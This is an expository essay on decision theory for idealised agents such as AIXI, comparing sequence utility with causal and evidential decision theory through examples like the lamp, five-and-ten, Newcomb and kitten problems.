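$U$ can evaluate an action sequence whether or not the agent will carry it out, because a program is a rule from inputs to outputs that also covers inputs nobody supplies. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes the task of $U$ as computing everything that happens when the agent performs the given actions in the given program, and then judging how desirable it is. For an infinite sequence the computation never ends, but if $U$ is continuous, a long enough run determines the utility to within any margin we choose.

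The agent can use the same method to answer questions about the past. Once it has pressed and seen "on", it can rule out the program with the broken lamp. To find out what would have happened if it had waited, it runs the remaining programs again from the start, with "wait" as the first input. The lamp program then prints "off". Evidence from the actions the agent took helps it judge actions it didn't take, because a single program covers both.

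### Why conditioning fails

Another approach is to treat the agent's own actions as uncertain events and ask for the probability of the percepts given the actions. The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{P(\text{percepts and actions})}{P(\text{actions})}$$

Suppose the agent has two possible actions and models each choice as the toss of a fair coin, independent of the world. Any particular sequence of $n$ actions then has probability $2^{-n}$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. Every infinite sequence, including the one the agent will perform, is less probable than any of its finite beginnings, so its probability is 0 and the ratio becomes 0/0.

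Conditioning on a finite run of actions still works. The probability of $n$ particular actions together with $n$ particular percepts is $2^{-n}$ times the probability that the world returns those percepts given those actions. Dividing by $2^{-n}$, the probability of the actions, leaves the second factor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this construction to turn any world model that takes actions as inputs into a joint distribution over whole histories. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, each action gets probability $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, although they note that other fixed probabilities would also work.

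Conditioning on longer and longer beginnings of an infinite sequence gives the right utility in the limit if the utility function is continuous, but can give a badly wrong one otherwise. In the waiting example, choosing "a" forever has utility 0, and choosing "b" for the first time at step $n$ has utility $1-1/n$. If we condition on $n$ choices of "a" and leave the rest to the coin, the coin is certain to produce a "b" eventually, at step $n+1$ or later, so the expected utility is at least $1-1/(n+1)$. This approaches 1 instead of 0 as $n$ grows, because for every $n$ we are evaluating an agent that starts tossing coins after step $n$, not one that chooses "a" forever.

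Feeding the actions in as inputs avoids the division. Given any infinite action sequence, the weighted world programs assign a probability to each finite run of percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define an environment as a function that takes an infinite action sequence and returns a probability distribution over percepts. Such a function is called a conditional semimeasure, but they point out that it is not a conditional probability, since it is not derived from a joint distribution over actions and percepts. The function doesn't need a probability for the actions, so it can be applied even to actions that would have had probability 0.

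Conditioning fails even for a single choice if the agent can predict itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. An accurate description of that world gives probability 0 to every action the agent won't take. Adding some randomness makes the conditional probabilities defined but not necessarily useful. In the paper's example, an agent almost always takes an inferior action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. If it learns that it takes the best action, it should conclude that its hardware is damaged, and it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. Conditioning may therefore rank the best action below the inferior one, because it takes into account what would cause the action, which running a world program on the best action does not do.

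### Regret, and preferences about policies

Since $U$ receives the program itself, it can run that program on other actions and compare the results. This allows $U$ to express regret, the difference between what the agent got and what it could have got in the same world. If $V(q, a_1a_2\dots)$ is an ordinary utility function, such as the one for the lamp, the regret is

$$R(q,a_1a_2\dots)=\sup_{b_1b_2\dots}V(q,b_1b_2\dots)\;-\;V(q,a_1a_2\dots)$$

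where $b_1b_2\dots$ ranges over all infinite action sequences. With the working lamp, the best sequence has value 1, so an agent that waits forever has a regret of 1. With the broken lamp, nothing it could have done would have helped, and its regret is 0. But the history is the same in both cases: the agent waits and sees "off" at every step. A utility function that receives only the history has to give both cases the same score, so it cannot express regret.

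A history function can only give an average over the programs that agree with the history, as with the bell in the distant house. If the program with the working lamp has twice the weight of the one with the broken lamp, an agent that has only waited has an average regret of 2/3.

Subtracting regret from the score does not by itself change the agent's choices, because the first term of $R$ depends on the program and not on the policy. The policy with the lowest expected regret is therefore also the one with the highest expected $V$. An agent that especially dislikes large regrets can choose differently. Suppose the lamp works with probability 0.8, pressing is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it is broken, and waiting is worth 0.75 in either case.

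| | Press | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Regret if the lamp works | 0 | 0.25 |
| Regret if the lamp is broken | 0.75 | 0 |
| Expected regret | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Expected squared regret | 0.1125 | 0.05 |

An agent that minimises expected regret presses, as does one that maximises expected value, but an agent that minimises expected squared regret waits. Mennen's existence theorem covers both regret minimisers, since regret and its square are bounded and continuous whenever $V$ is.

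There are also preferences that neither kind of utility function can express. One person would return a lost wallet and another would keep it, but neither ever comes across one. If they otherwise act alike in the same world, the program, the actions and the history are identical, and so is every score. Running the program again can show what would follow if somebody kept a wallet, but not which of the two people would keep it, because that is a fact about their policies. $U(q, a_1a_2\dots)$ therefore can't express a preference for being honest, over and above acting honestly.

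The two policies can still differ in expected utility, because the agent doesn't know which program it is in, and it finds a wallet in some of the possible programs. But the function can't assign higher utility to honesty in a world where honesty is never tested. To do that, it would have to take the policy itself as an input, as utility functions do in some theories that score policies.

### Beliefs that experience does not correct

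Running programs on other actions gives definite answers, but their accuracy depends on the weights on the programs. An agent that always waits sees "off" whether the lamp works or not. Its evidence fits both programs equally well, so if the working lamp starts with twice the weight of the broken one, the ratio stays at two to one forever. Leike and Hutter describe this as a general feature of AIXI, which learns to predict the rewards of its own actions correctly but does not in general learn the value of actions it doesn't take. Similarly, an agent that interprets the end of its percepts as death gathers evidence, by surviving, that its own course of action is safe, but it may go on believing that some other course would kill it.

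A single press would answer the question about the lamp. But the agent will press only if it expects the test to be worthwhile, and that expectation depends on the beliefs the test would check.

Leike and Hutter show how badly this can go. They take any policy $\pi$ that an algorithm can compute, such as "always wait", and construct a world $\nu$ that punishes every deviation from it. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the world $\nu$ returns percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$, the mixture of all programs. If the agent ever does anything else, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then combine the two into a new prior:

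$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior $\xi'$ still gives every computable world positive weight, so it meets the formal definition of a universal prior. It is called the dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

To prove this, suppose rewards are discounted and scaled so that a whole future is worth between 0 and 1. While the agent follows $\pi$, the worlds $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between their probabilities, and the agent keeps giving $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. A deviation is worth 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as doing so is worth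 more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent remains about 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell, and it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than a hundredth of the value of the best possible future.

If the agent deviated and still received a positive reward, that would refute $\nu$ at once. It never deviates because it expects the result to be ruinous. The same construction should work for sequence utility, with a program that destroys whatever has value under $U$ as soon as the agent departs from $\pi$.

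Their paper also contains a prior that makes the agent indifferent between policies. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ steps, each program begins with $m$ random bits, which determine the steps at which it swaps the agent's action for the other one. Averaged over all possible strings of bits, the percepts don't depend on the actions. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

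These priors are artificial. The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ depend on the language in which we write the programs, and Leike and Hutter choose languages that cause these problems. They concede that the language behind the indifferent agent is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. In a more ordinary language, a program that sends the agent to hell for disobeying might be 30 bits longer than one that doesn't. It would then start with about a billionth of the other program's weight and stay at that ratio while the agent obeyed, so it would have little influence on the agent.

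Leike and Hutter's results show that the choice of language matters much more for action than for prediction. When a system only predicts a computable sequence, changing the language changes the bound on its errors by at most a constant. AIXI has no comparable guarantee. As remedies, Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration and optimism about untested possibilities. Either would make the agent try actions it would otherwise avoid because of its prior, but trying them would be disastrous in a world where deviation really is punished.

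A regretful agent cares about some things that exploration can't settle. Suppose an agent calls "heads" or "tails" and sees only whether it won. It calls "tails" and loses. One program that could produce this result compares the call with a stored coin that shows heads, so calling "heads" would have won. Another prints "lost" whatever the call. Now add their mirror images, a program whose stored coin shows tails and one that always prints "won", and give all four equal weight. Either call then wins with probability 1/2 with either kind of program. The same is true over many rounds if one family of programs stores random lists of coin faces and the other stores random lists of results, so no experiment with calls can distinguish the two families. But a losing agent has something to regret only in the first family, so how much it regrets a loss depends on the relative weights of the two families,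 which evidence can't change.

### When the action is not an input

All of this assumes that the agent's action enters the world program from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to a video game player who sees the game as a function from button presses to pictures. An embedded agent is inside the game. Which action it takes is a fact about the world like any other, and there is no obvious place to insert a different one.

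They illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. For a dualistic agent the problem is trivial. The world program reads "5" or "10" and pays that amount, so the agent runs it on both inputs and takes the ten. Now suppose that the world program contains the agent's own source code and takes no input, and that the agent can reason about both programs:

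```
World:  if Agent returns 10, return 10
        if Agent returns 5,  return 5

Agent:  search for a proof of a sentence of the form
          "if Agent returns 5, World returns x, and
           if Agent returns 10, World returns y"
        if a proof with x greater than y turns up, return 5
        otherwise return 10
```

The agent seems certain to take the ten, since five dollars is less than ten. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$. In symbols, with $\Box$ for "it is provable that":

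$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

Let $P$ be the sentence "if Agent returns 5, World returns 5, and if Agent returns 10, World returns 0". Suppose $P$ is provable. Then the agent eventually finds the proof and returns 5, because 5 is more than 0. The world returns 5 too, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not return 10, and in ordinary logic "if $X$, then $Y$" is true whenever $X$ is false. So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove $P$. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five-dollar bill.

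Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, which is true only because the agent rejects the ten. More thought does not correct the mistake, since the agent makes the conclusion true by acting on it. Changing the agent's instructions so that they no longer treat the ten as the default does not reliably prevent this. An agent that acted on the shortest proof about either bill would take the ten here, because the correct proof is very short. But in an equivalent world that is harder to analyse, the correct proof is longer, while the spurious proof is nearly the same length.

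Uncertainty does not reliably solve the problem either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way within that 95%. A more promising idea is to make the agent occasionally take each action, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant discusses an agent with a private source of random bits that nothing else in the world responds to. He argues that conditioning on those bits is like intervening from outside to change what the agent does, so a true source of randomness would let the agent follow causal decision theory. The assumption that nothing else responds to the bits restores the boundary between agent and world that embedding had removed.

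Even then, an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might escape the interviewer's notice or seem unimportant, while a settled policy of stealing would cost the applicant the job. If the applicant learned about theft only from its random experiments, it would overestimate how profitable theft is.

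A sequence utility assumes that the world has already been divided into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes. The problem looks easy from outside because we have already made that division, which Demski and Garrabrant remark is most of the work. For a physical agent, it may not even be clear where to divide. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of such an agent contains transistors or neurons, but no single item called "the action". They mention an agent that might overheat and for which some actions require more computation than others. A model that replaces the hardware with an input may leave out the heat.

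### AIXI with its own actions in the model

One way to embed AIXI, at least in its own beliefs, is to stop treating its actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter study a version they call joint AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that receive no actions and generate the whole history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, so the same rules have to explain the agent's behaviour and the world's. In a post with the same title as the paper, Wyeth (2025) reports that he could find no solid formal proof of the long-held assumption that AIXI fails as an embedded agent.

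After a history $h$, joint AIXI predicts the result of an action $a_t$ by conditioning:

$$P(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{P(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{P(h\,a_t)}$$

The denominator is never 0, because each finite history has a program that generates it. But a hypothesis now gains weight if it predicted the agent's actions well, so the agent treats its own choices, even those it is only considering, as evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a kind of evidential decision theory. Dualistic AIXI instead adjusts each program's weight only according to how well the program predicts the percepts.

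The main negative result concerns a very simple world, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step and the percept is a copy of the action. Dualistic AIXI learns this whatever the agent does. The copying program has a fixed weight and is always right, so the probability that dualistic AIXI gives to the whole run of correct percepts never falls below some positive constant. For joint AIXI, there is an infinite action sequence on which that probability tends to 0. On this sequence, its probability for the correct next percept never converges to 1, although a person would notice the pattern within a few steps. The proof adapts an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which shows that a universal predictor can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it.

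In the long run, the whole shortfall is probability lost when programs stop producing output, and the wrong percept gets almost none of it. If joint AIXI rescales its predictions at each step to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic world that keeps returning percepts, so the probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that this extends to worlds that involve chance, but leave the question open.

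No algorithm can produce the harmful action sequence, and the theorem assumes an adversary chose it. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because AIXI is not computable, so its actions come from a process outside its own hypotheses, and they know of no useful guarantee about those actions. But joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so it is unknown whether it would behave well in reasonable worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents joint AIXI as an illustration of how embedding can fail, not as a proposed solution. It adds that probably no algorithm can approximate joint AIXI from below.

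Not every model of the agent's own actions causes trouble. If the agent's prior treats its policy and its world as independent, then its actions carry no information about the world, and conditioning on them gives the dualistic predictions, up to a constant factor in the weights. The fair-coin model is a simple case of this. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that turns each joint hypothesis into a world that takes actions as inputs before averaging. The hypotheses can still link actions to hidden facts, but they gain or lose weight only through their predictions of percepts. Unlike joint AIXI's mixture, this one gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that dualistic AIXI gives it, so it learns the copying world.

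Wyeth and Hutter favour an embedded version called reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It gives the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. The agent and the worlds it considers then have the same level of computing power, so its hypotheses can include a world that contains an agent like itself. The agent's actions no longer come from outside its hypotheses, and there is no reason to treat them as the work of an adversary. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

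## In what sense is maximising sequence utility causal decision theory?

A dualistic agent feeds its actions into a world program from outside, just as causal decision theory sets actions by intervention. The expected utility of a policy also has the same form as David Lewis's formula for causal decision theory, with world programs in place of his dependency hypotheses. But an agent can use this formula and still make the choices of evidential decision theory. An agent with sequence utility also treats its past actions differently from the sequential version of causal decision theory that Everitt, Leike and Hutter defined.

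### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

Brad Armendt counts four versions of causal decision theory, by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Jordan Howard Sobel. He finds them very similar in spirit, but with philosophically significant differences. Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome $o$ by the probability of a counterfactual:

$$\sum_{o}P(a\mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow}o)\,u(o)$$

The expression $a\mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow}o$ means "if the agent were to do $a$, then $o$ would happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested this approach in a 1972 letter to Lewis. On his account, the counterfactual is true if $o$ happens in the nearest possible world in which the agent does $a$. When outcomes depend on chance, the probabilities in the formula may not sum to 1. For example, if nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about how it would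 have landed, in which case neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true.

Lewis's formula, $\sum_{K}P(K)\,u(K,a)$, uses the probabilities of dependency hypotheses instead. In Newcomb's problem, one such hypothesis is that the opaque box contains a million dollars whatever the agent does, and another is that it is empty whatever the agent does. $P(K)$ is the same for every action, because choosing an action can't change how things depend on the agent's actions.

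To compare these formulas with sequence utility, let $w(q)$ be the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, rescaled so that the weights of all programs sum to 1. The expected utility of a policy is then

$$\begin{aligned}EU(\pi)&=\sum_{q}w(q)\,U(q,a^{\pi q})\\&=\sum_{x}\Big(\sum_{q:\,U(q,a^{\pi q})=x}w(q)\Big)\,x\\&=\sum_{x}P(\pi\mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow}x)\,x\end{aligned}$$

The first line has the form of Lewis's formula:

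| Lewis | Sequence utility |
|---|---|
| dependency hypothesis $K$ | world program $q$ |
| probability $P(K)$ | weight $w(q)$ |
| action $a$ | policy $\pi$ |
| utility $u(K,a)$ | utility $U(q,a^{\pi q})$ |

The second line groups the programs in which the policy achieves the same utility $x$. Their total weight is the probability that the agent's utility would be $x$ if it followed $\pi$, so the third line has the form of Gibbard and Harper's formula. The difficulty with coins doesn't arise, because every program is deterministic. A program that contains a coin determines how the coin would land, so the agent's uncertainty about the coin is uncertainty about which program the agent is in.

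When the agent chooses one action at a time, the programs and their weights also stay the same whichever next action $a_k$ it considers. This is because the step-by-step formula sums over the programs that agree with the history, which contains only actions the agent has already taken. An evidential decision theorist would give more weight to programs in which $a_k$ is likely, but a world program takes the agent's action as an input and doesn't assign it a probability.

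The kitten problem illustrates this. In the numerical version by Everitt and colleagues, half of all agents have the parasite, and 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers pet the kitten. Petting has a utility of 1 and the parasite has a utility of −10. Two programs of equal length can represent this, one with the parasite and one without. Petting then has an expected utility of $\tfrac12(-9)+\tfrac12(1)=-4$, and not petting has $\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(0)=-5$, so the agent pets the kitten, as causal decision theory recommends. The 80% and 20% figures enter only the calculation for evidential decision theory, which gives −7 for petting and −2 for not petting.

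The correspondence does not extend to Sobel's version, which counts a possible outcome only if it is already the case and would remain so, or if the action would cause it. Schwarz objects in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that if this restriction makes any difference, the probabilities for some actions sum to less than 1, which pulls their expected utility towards 0. Suppose an agent can take a dollar or half a dollar and is 90% sure that it will take the half-dollar. On an extreme reading of the restriction, only worlds where the agent really performs the action count. Taking the dollar then has an expected utility of 0.10, and taking the half-dollar has 0.45.

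World programs avoid this problem because their weights have the same total for every policy. $U$ can also depend on things that an action does not cause. For example, an agent may want to tell the truth, although making a statement does not usually cause it to be true. The philosopher Brian Hedden has suggested the name "counterfactual decision theory" because the theory recommends options that would have good outcomes, whether or not the option causes every good feature of the outcome.

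### Sequential causal decision theory

Everitt and colleagues extended causal decision theory to an agent that acts repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state $s$ can influence every action and every percept, and each action and percept can influence everything after it. If $h_i$ is the history before step $i$, the agent's model $\mu$ of the world and itself is

$$\mu(s,a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)\,\mu(e_i\mid s,h_ia_i)$$

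The factor $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_i$ if the hidden state is $s$. It must be above 0 for every action, since otherwise the agent couldn't condition on taking that action.

Sequential causal decision theory, or SCDT, defines the value of taking action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, and following policy $\pi$ from then on, as

$$V^{\pi}(h_ta_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_t,do(a_t))\,\Big(u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h_ta_te_t)\Big)$$

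The last term is the value of continuing with $\pi$ after the new percept, and it is 0 once the agent reaches the end of a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. SCDT recommends a policy that chooses an action with the highest value after every history, assuming the agent will follow the same policy later.

To calculate the probability of the next percept, we delete the factor $\mu(a_t\mid s,h_t)$ from the model. The joint probability of $s$, $h_t$ and $e_t$ is then $\mu(s,h_t)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h_ta_t)$. Intervening at step $t$ doesn't change the probability of the earlier history, so we divide by $\mu(h_t)$ and sum over the hidden states:

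$$\mu(e_t\mid h_t,do(a_t))=\sum_{s}\mu(s\mid h_t)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h_ta_t)$$

SAEDT, the sequential form of evidential decision theory that conditions on the next action, uses the same formula as SCDT but with $\mu(s\mid h_ta_t)$ in place of $\mu(s\mid h_t)$. The two can therefore assign different probabilities to the next percept only if the next action is evidence about the hidden state.

A causal decision theorist could also intervene on the whole future policy instead of only the next action. Everitt and colleagues prove that this makes no difference to the probability of the next percept:

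1. Fix a hidden state $s$. Intervening on every action from step $t$ to step $m$ deletes all the factors for those actions. The probability of the percepts $e_t\dots e_m$ is then the product of the factors $\mu(e_i\mid s,h_i\pi(h_i))$ for $i=t,\dots,m$.
2. Sum over the possible values of the last percept, $e_m$. It appears only in the last factor, and the values of that factor sum to 1, so the factor disappears.
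3. Do the same for $e_{m-1}$ and every earlier percept back to $e_{t+1}$. Only $\mu(e_t\mid s,h_t\pi(h_t))$ is left.
4. Average over the hidden states, using the probabilities $\mu(s\mid h_t)$. This gives the formula above for intervening on the next action, with $a_t=\pi(h_t)$.

Future interventions carry no information about the hidden state, so they can't change what the agent expects to see next. Conditioning on future actions can change that expectation, which is why evidential decision theory has two sequential forms.

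### Evidential choices from the same formula

Leonard Savage's theory of choice ranks each action $a$ by $\sum_eP_a(e)\,u(e)$, where $P_a$ is that action's probability distribution over percepts $e$. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the formula does not specify how to obtain $P_a$ when a hidden state influences both the action and the percept. Setting $P_a(e)$ to $P(e\mid do(a))$ gives causal decision theory, and setting it to $P(e\mid a)$ gives evidential decision theory.

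Representation theorems also leave open the choice between causal and evidential decision theory. These theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. In 1999, James Joyce proved one that yields either theory, depending on how we interpret the probabilities.

The formula for sequence utility has the same gap. Suppose the agent with the kitten considers three programs. In the first, with weight 0.2, the agent has the parasite whatever it does. In the second, with weight 0.6, it gets the parasite if and only if it pets the kitten. In the third, with weight 0.2, it never has the parasite.

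| Programs | Pet | Don't pet |
|---|---|---|
| parasite whatever it does (0.5), no parasite whatever it does (0.5) | −4 | −5 |
| parasite whatever it does (0.2), parasite only if it pets (0.6), no parasite whatever it does (0.2) | −7 | −2 |

In both rows, the weights are the same for either action, so the calculation follows Lewis's formula. But the agent in the second row gets the same values as evidential decision theory and doesn't pet the kitten, because it mistakenly believes there is a 60% chance that its choice determines whether it gets the parasite. Given that belief, causal decision theory also recommends not petting. So fixed weights ensure that the agent acts on the dependencies in its programs, but those dependencies may not match real causes.

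*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains how to learn the right probabilities. Observing what similar agents do and what happens to them is enough for evidential decision theory. For causal decision theory, an experimenter can randomly assign actions to similar agents. The experimenter must be outside the system, so that a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem can't foresee the assignments. An agent that knew only how often other people pet kittens and get ill could easily form beliefs like those in the second row.

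A causal model must also specify what an intervention changes. MacDermott and colleagues consider two agents that run the same source code. Changing one agent's policy could mean changing the result of compiling the code on one machine, or changing that result on every machine that runs the code. The intervention also changes the other agent's policy only on the second reading. They call the second reading a logical notion of causality, and note that Pearl's notion is the first, physical one.

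Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals are open to a similar dispute. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that their formula can recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper call a fact causally independent of the choice between two actions if it would hold after one action exactly when it would hold after the other. If the predictor is also reliable in nearby possible worlds, the opaque box contains the million in the nearest world where the agent takes one box, and is empty in the nearest world where the agent takes both. Whether the million is in the box is therefore not causally independent of the choice on their definition, and with Dorst's utilities one-boxing scores 100 and two-boxing scores 10.

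Dorst concludes that counterfactuals do not always track causation. He gives the example of someone who can visit a zoo today and will never have another chance. If they go, then a year ago they were one year away from visiting a zoo, and if they don't go, they weren't. But today's choice doesn't cause anything that happened last year.

A defender of Gibbard and Harper can reply that we should compare worlds with the same past up to the moment of choice. The million is then either present in both worlds or absent from both, so two-boxing pays more. This reply works for Newcomb's problem, but it makes the verdict depend on a rule about which worlds are nearest. World programs can represent both readings. One program might fix the box's content before it reads the agent's choice, while another might calculate the content from the choice.

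### What belongs in the hidden state

SCDT and SAEDT always agree if there is only one hidden state, because its probability is 1 whatever the agent does. And any model $\mu$ can be turned into a model with a single hidden state, $s_0$:

$$\mu'(s_0,h)=\sum_{s}\mu(s,h)$$

The new model gives every history the same probability as the old one did, so it doesn't change SAEDT's choices. But it changes SCDT's choices wherever the two theories disagreed. In the kitten problem, the parasite changes from a hidden fact that influences petting to a chance outcome, with probability 80% after petting and 20% after not petting. SCDT then recommends not petting, as in the second row of the table.

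SCDT's advice therefore depends on which uncertainty the modeller puts in the hidden state and which they attribute to chance. Everitt and colleagues say that a general principle for deciding this is still an open question. In the parasite example, the answer is clear from biology, since petting the kitten cannot cause an infection that was there before the agent saw the kitten.

Using deterministic world programs may not settle the question, because dividing up the uncertainty differently need not change the agent's choices. In a comment collected in *All of Anja's Comments + Replies*, Heinisch says that AIXI with deterministic programs is pretty much equivalent to AIXI with semimeasures, which assign probabilities to percepts. The person she was answering would accept semimeasures only if the correct one, together with the observations, determined everything that happens in the environment.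 This extra information matters if utility depends on facts the agent can't observe, but it isn't needed to predict percepts.

For example, we can merge the two equally weighted kitten programs into one random program. The merged program gives the agent the parasite with probability 50% whether or not the agent pets the kitten, so the agent still pets it. The merger in SCDT has a different result because it starts from a model that still contains the agent's tendency to pet. If we delete the tendency first and then merge the hidden states, the probability of the parasite is 50% for both actions. If we merge first, it is 80% for petting and 20% for not petting, and the later intervention changes nothing. Sequence utility applies only after we have turned the model into a rule from actions to percepts, so it doesn't determine which order is right.

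The correlation may also disappear when the agent thinks about its own motives. The "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory is that a sophisticated agent can examine its beliefs and desires until its action gives it no further evidence about the hidden state. If it feels an urge to pet the kitten, the urge may already provide all the evidence that petting would. Some philosophers have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue against this defence. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that it works for some deliberative processes if we understand rational deliberation properly. Where the defence works, causal and evidential decision theory agree even though the model has several hidden states.

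### Past actions as evidence

SCDT intervenes only on the action the agent is about to take. Once the agent has taken it, the action becomes part of the history and counts as evidence about the hidden state. By Bayes' rule, after step $t$,

$$\mu(s\mid h_{t+1})\;\propto\;\mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)\,\mu(e_i\mid s,h_ia_i)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". An agent with sequence utility leaves out the factors for its actions and only rules out programs that would have returned different percepts.

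To see the difference, suppose the agent meets the kitten at step 1 but learns only at step 2 whether it has the parasite. Petting still gives it 1 immediately, and the parasite costs it 10 at step 2. Its action at step 2 makes no difference. With the same probabilities as before, the values of its first action are:

| | Pet | Don't pet |
|---|---|---|
| SCDT | $1+0.8\times(-10)=-7$ | $0+0.2\times(-10)=-2$ |
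| Sequence utility, two equal programs | $1+0.5\times(-10)=-4$ | $0+0.5\times(-10)=-5$ |

SCDT recommended petting when the agent felt the symptoms at once, but when the symptoms are delayed, it recommends against petting, as evidential decision theory does. The delay doesn't give the agent any more influence over the parasite. The recommendation changes because the value at step 2 depends on what the agent will believe then, and by then the agent will treat having petted as evidence about the parasite.

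This problem does not appear in Everitt and colleagues' three sequential examples, because the first action in each is equally likely in every hidden state. The case also does not contradict their proof about interventions on whole policies, which applies only to the next percept. If we intervene on both actions and then calculate the joint probability of both percepts, petting is worth −4 and not petting is worth −5, as with sequence utility.

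*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a related error that sequence models, such as large language models, can make when used to choose actions. If a model chooses an action by predicting what comes next, and then conditions on that action, it can wrongly treat its own choice as evidence about the task. The paper calls this a delusion. Suppose a model has learned from experts who know which of two doors hides a prize and choose the correct door 90% of the time. If the model then picks the left door at random, conditioning on that choice makes it 90% confident that the prize is on the left, although the choice carries no information about where the prize is.

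*Shaking the foundations* proposes treating each action as an intervention once the model has generated it, so that the agent learns about the task only through the effects of its actions. An agent with sequence utility treats its past actions in the same way. The remedy requires access to a causal model, or training that teaches the system to distinguish its own actions from observations. The paper adds that conditioning is harmless if no hidden factor influences both actions and observations. The term $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)$ is then the same for every $s$ and cancels out of Bayes' rule.

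Past actions can also be genuine evidence. If the model is right about how the parasite influences this agent's choices, then an agent that has petted the kitten should be 80% confident that it has the parasite. An agent with the two equally weighted programs would stay at 50% and might not pay for a worthwhile treatment. But if the 80% and 20% describe other people, and the agent chose by calculating expected utilities, its choice may not be evidence about the parasite. Everitt and colleagues assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent. They also acknowledge that the model will differ from reality, since the agent's policy is deterministic but its model gives every action a positive probability.

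An agent could combine the two approaches by ignoring the evidence from an action when it plans and using it afterwards, but it may then abandon its own plans. Suppose that at step 2 it can pay 6 for a treatment that removes the parasite before it does any harm. Before petting, the agent expects to lose 5 on average to the parasite, so it plans to refuse the treatment. After petting, it expects to lose 8, so it pays. An SCDT agent avoids this conflict by anticipating its later belief, and an agent that maximises sequence utility avoids it by never treating the action as evidence.

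### Is AIXI a causal decision theorist?

AIXI has world programs and fixed weights of the same kind, so the same comparison applies to it. Commentators disagree about whether it follows causal decision theory. Those who think it follows the theory point out that its actions are external inputs to its hypotheses and that the action under consideration never changes the hypotheses' weights. Everitt and colleagues instead place dualistic agents under Savage's theory, in which the causal and evidential versions of $P_a$ are two ways to fill in the same formula.

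The comments under Heinisch's post raise a question that bears on the comparison with Lewis, though they do not mention causal decision theory. One commenter imagines an agent that chooses twice between sending "A" and sending "B". It values AA at 10, AB at −1, BA at 0 and BB at 1. Between the two choices, a program will change its utility function so that it values AB at 10 and AA at −1. If it sends "A" first, it will therefore send "B" next, which is the worst result by its present values. It does better to send "B" first, because it will then send "B" again and get 1.

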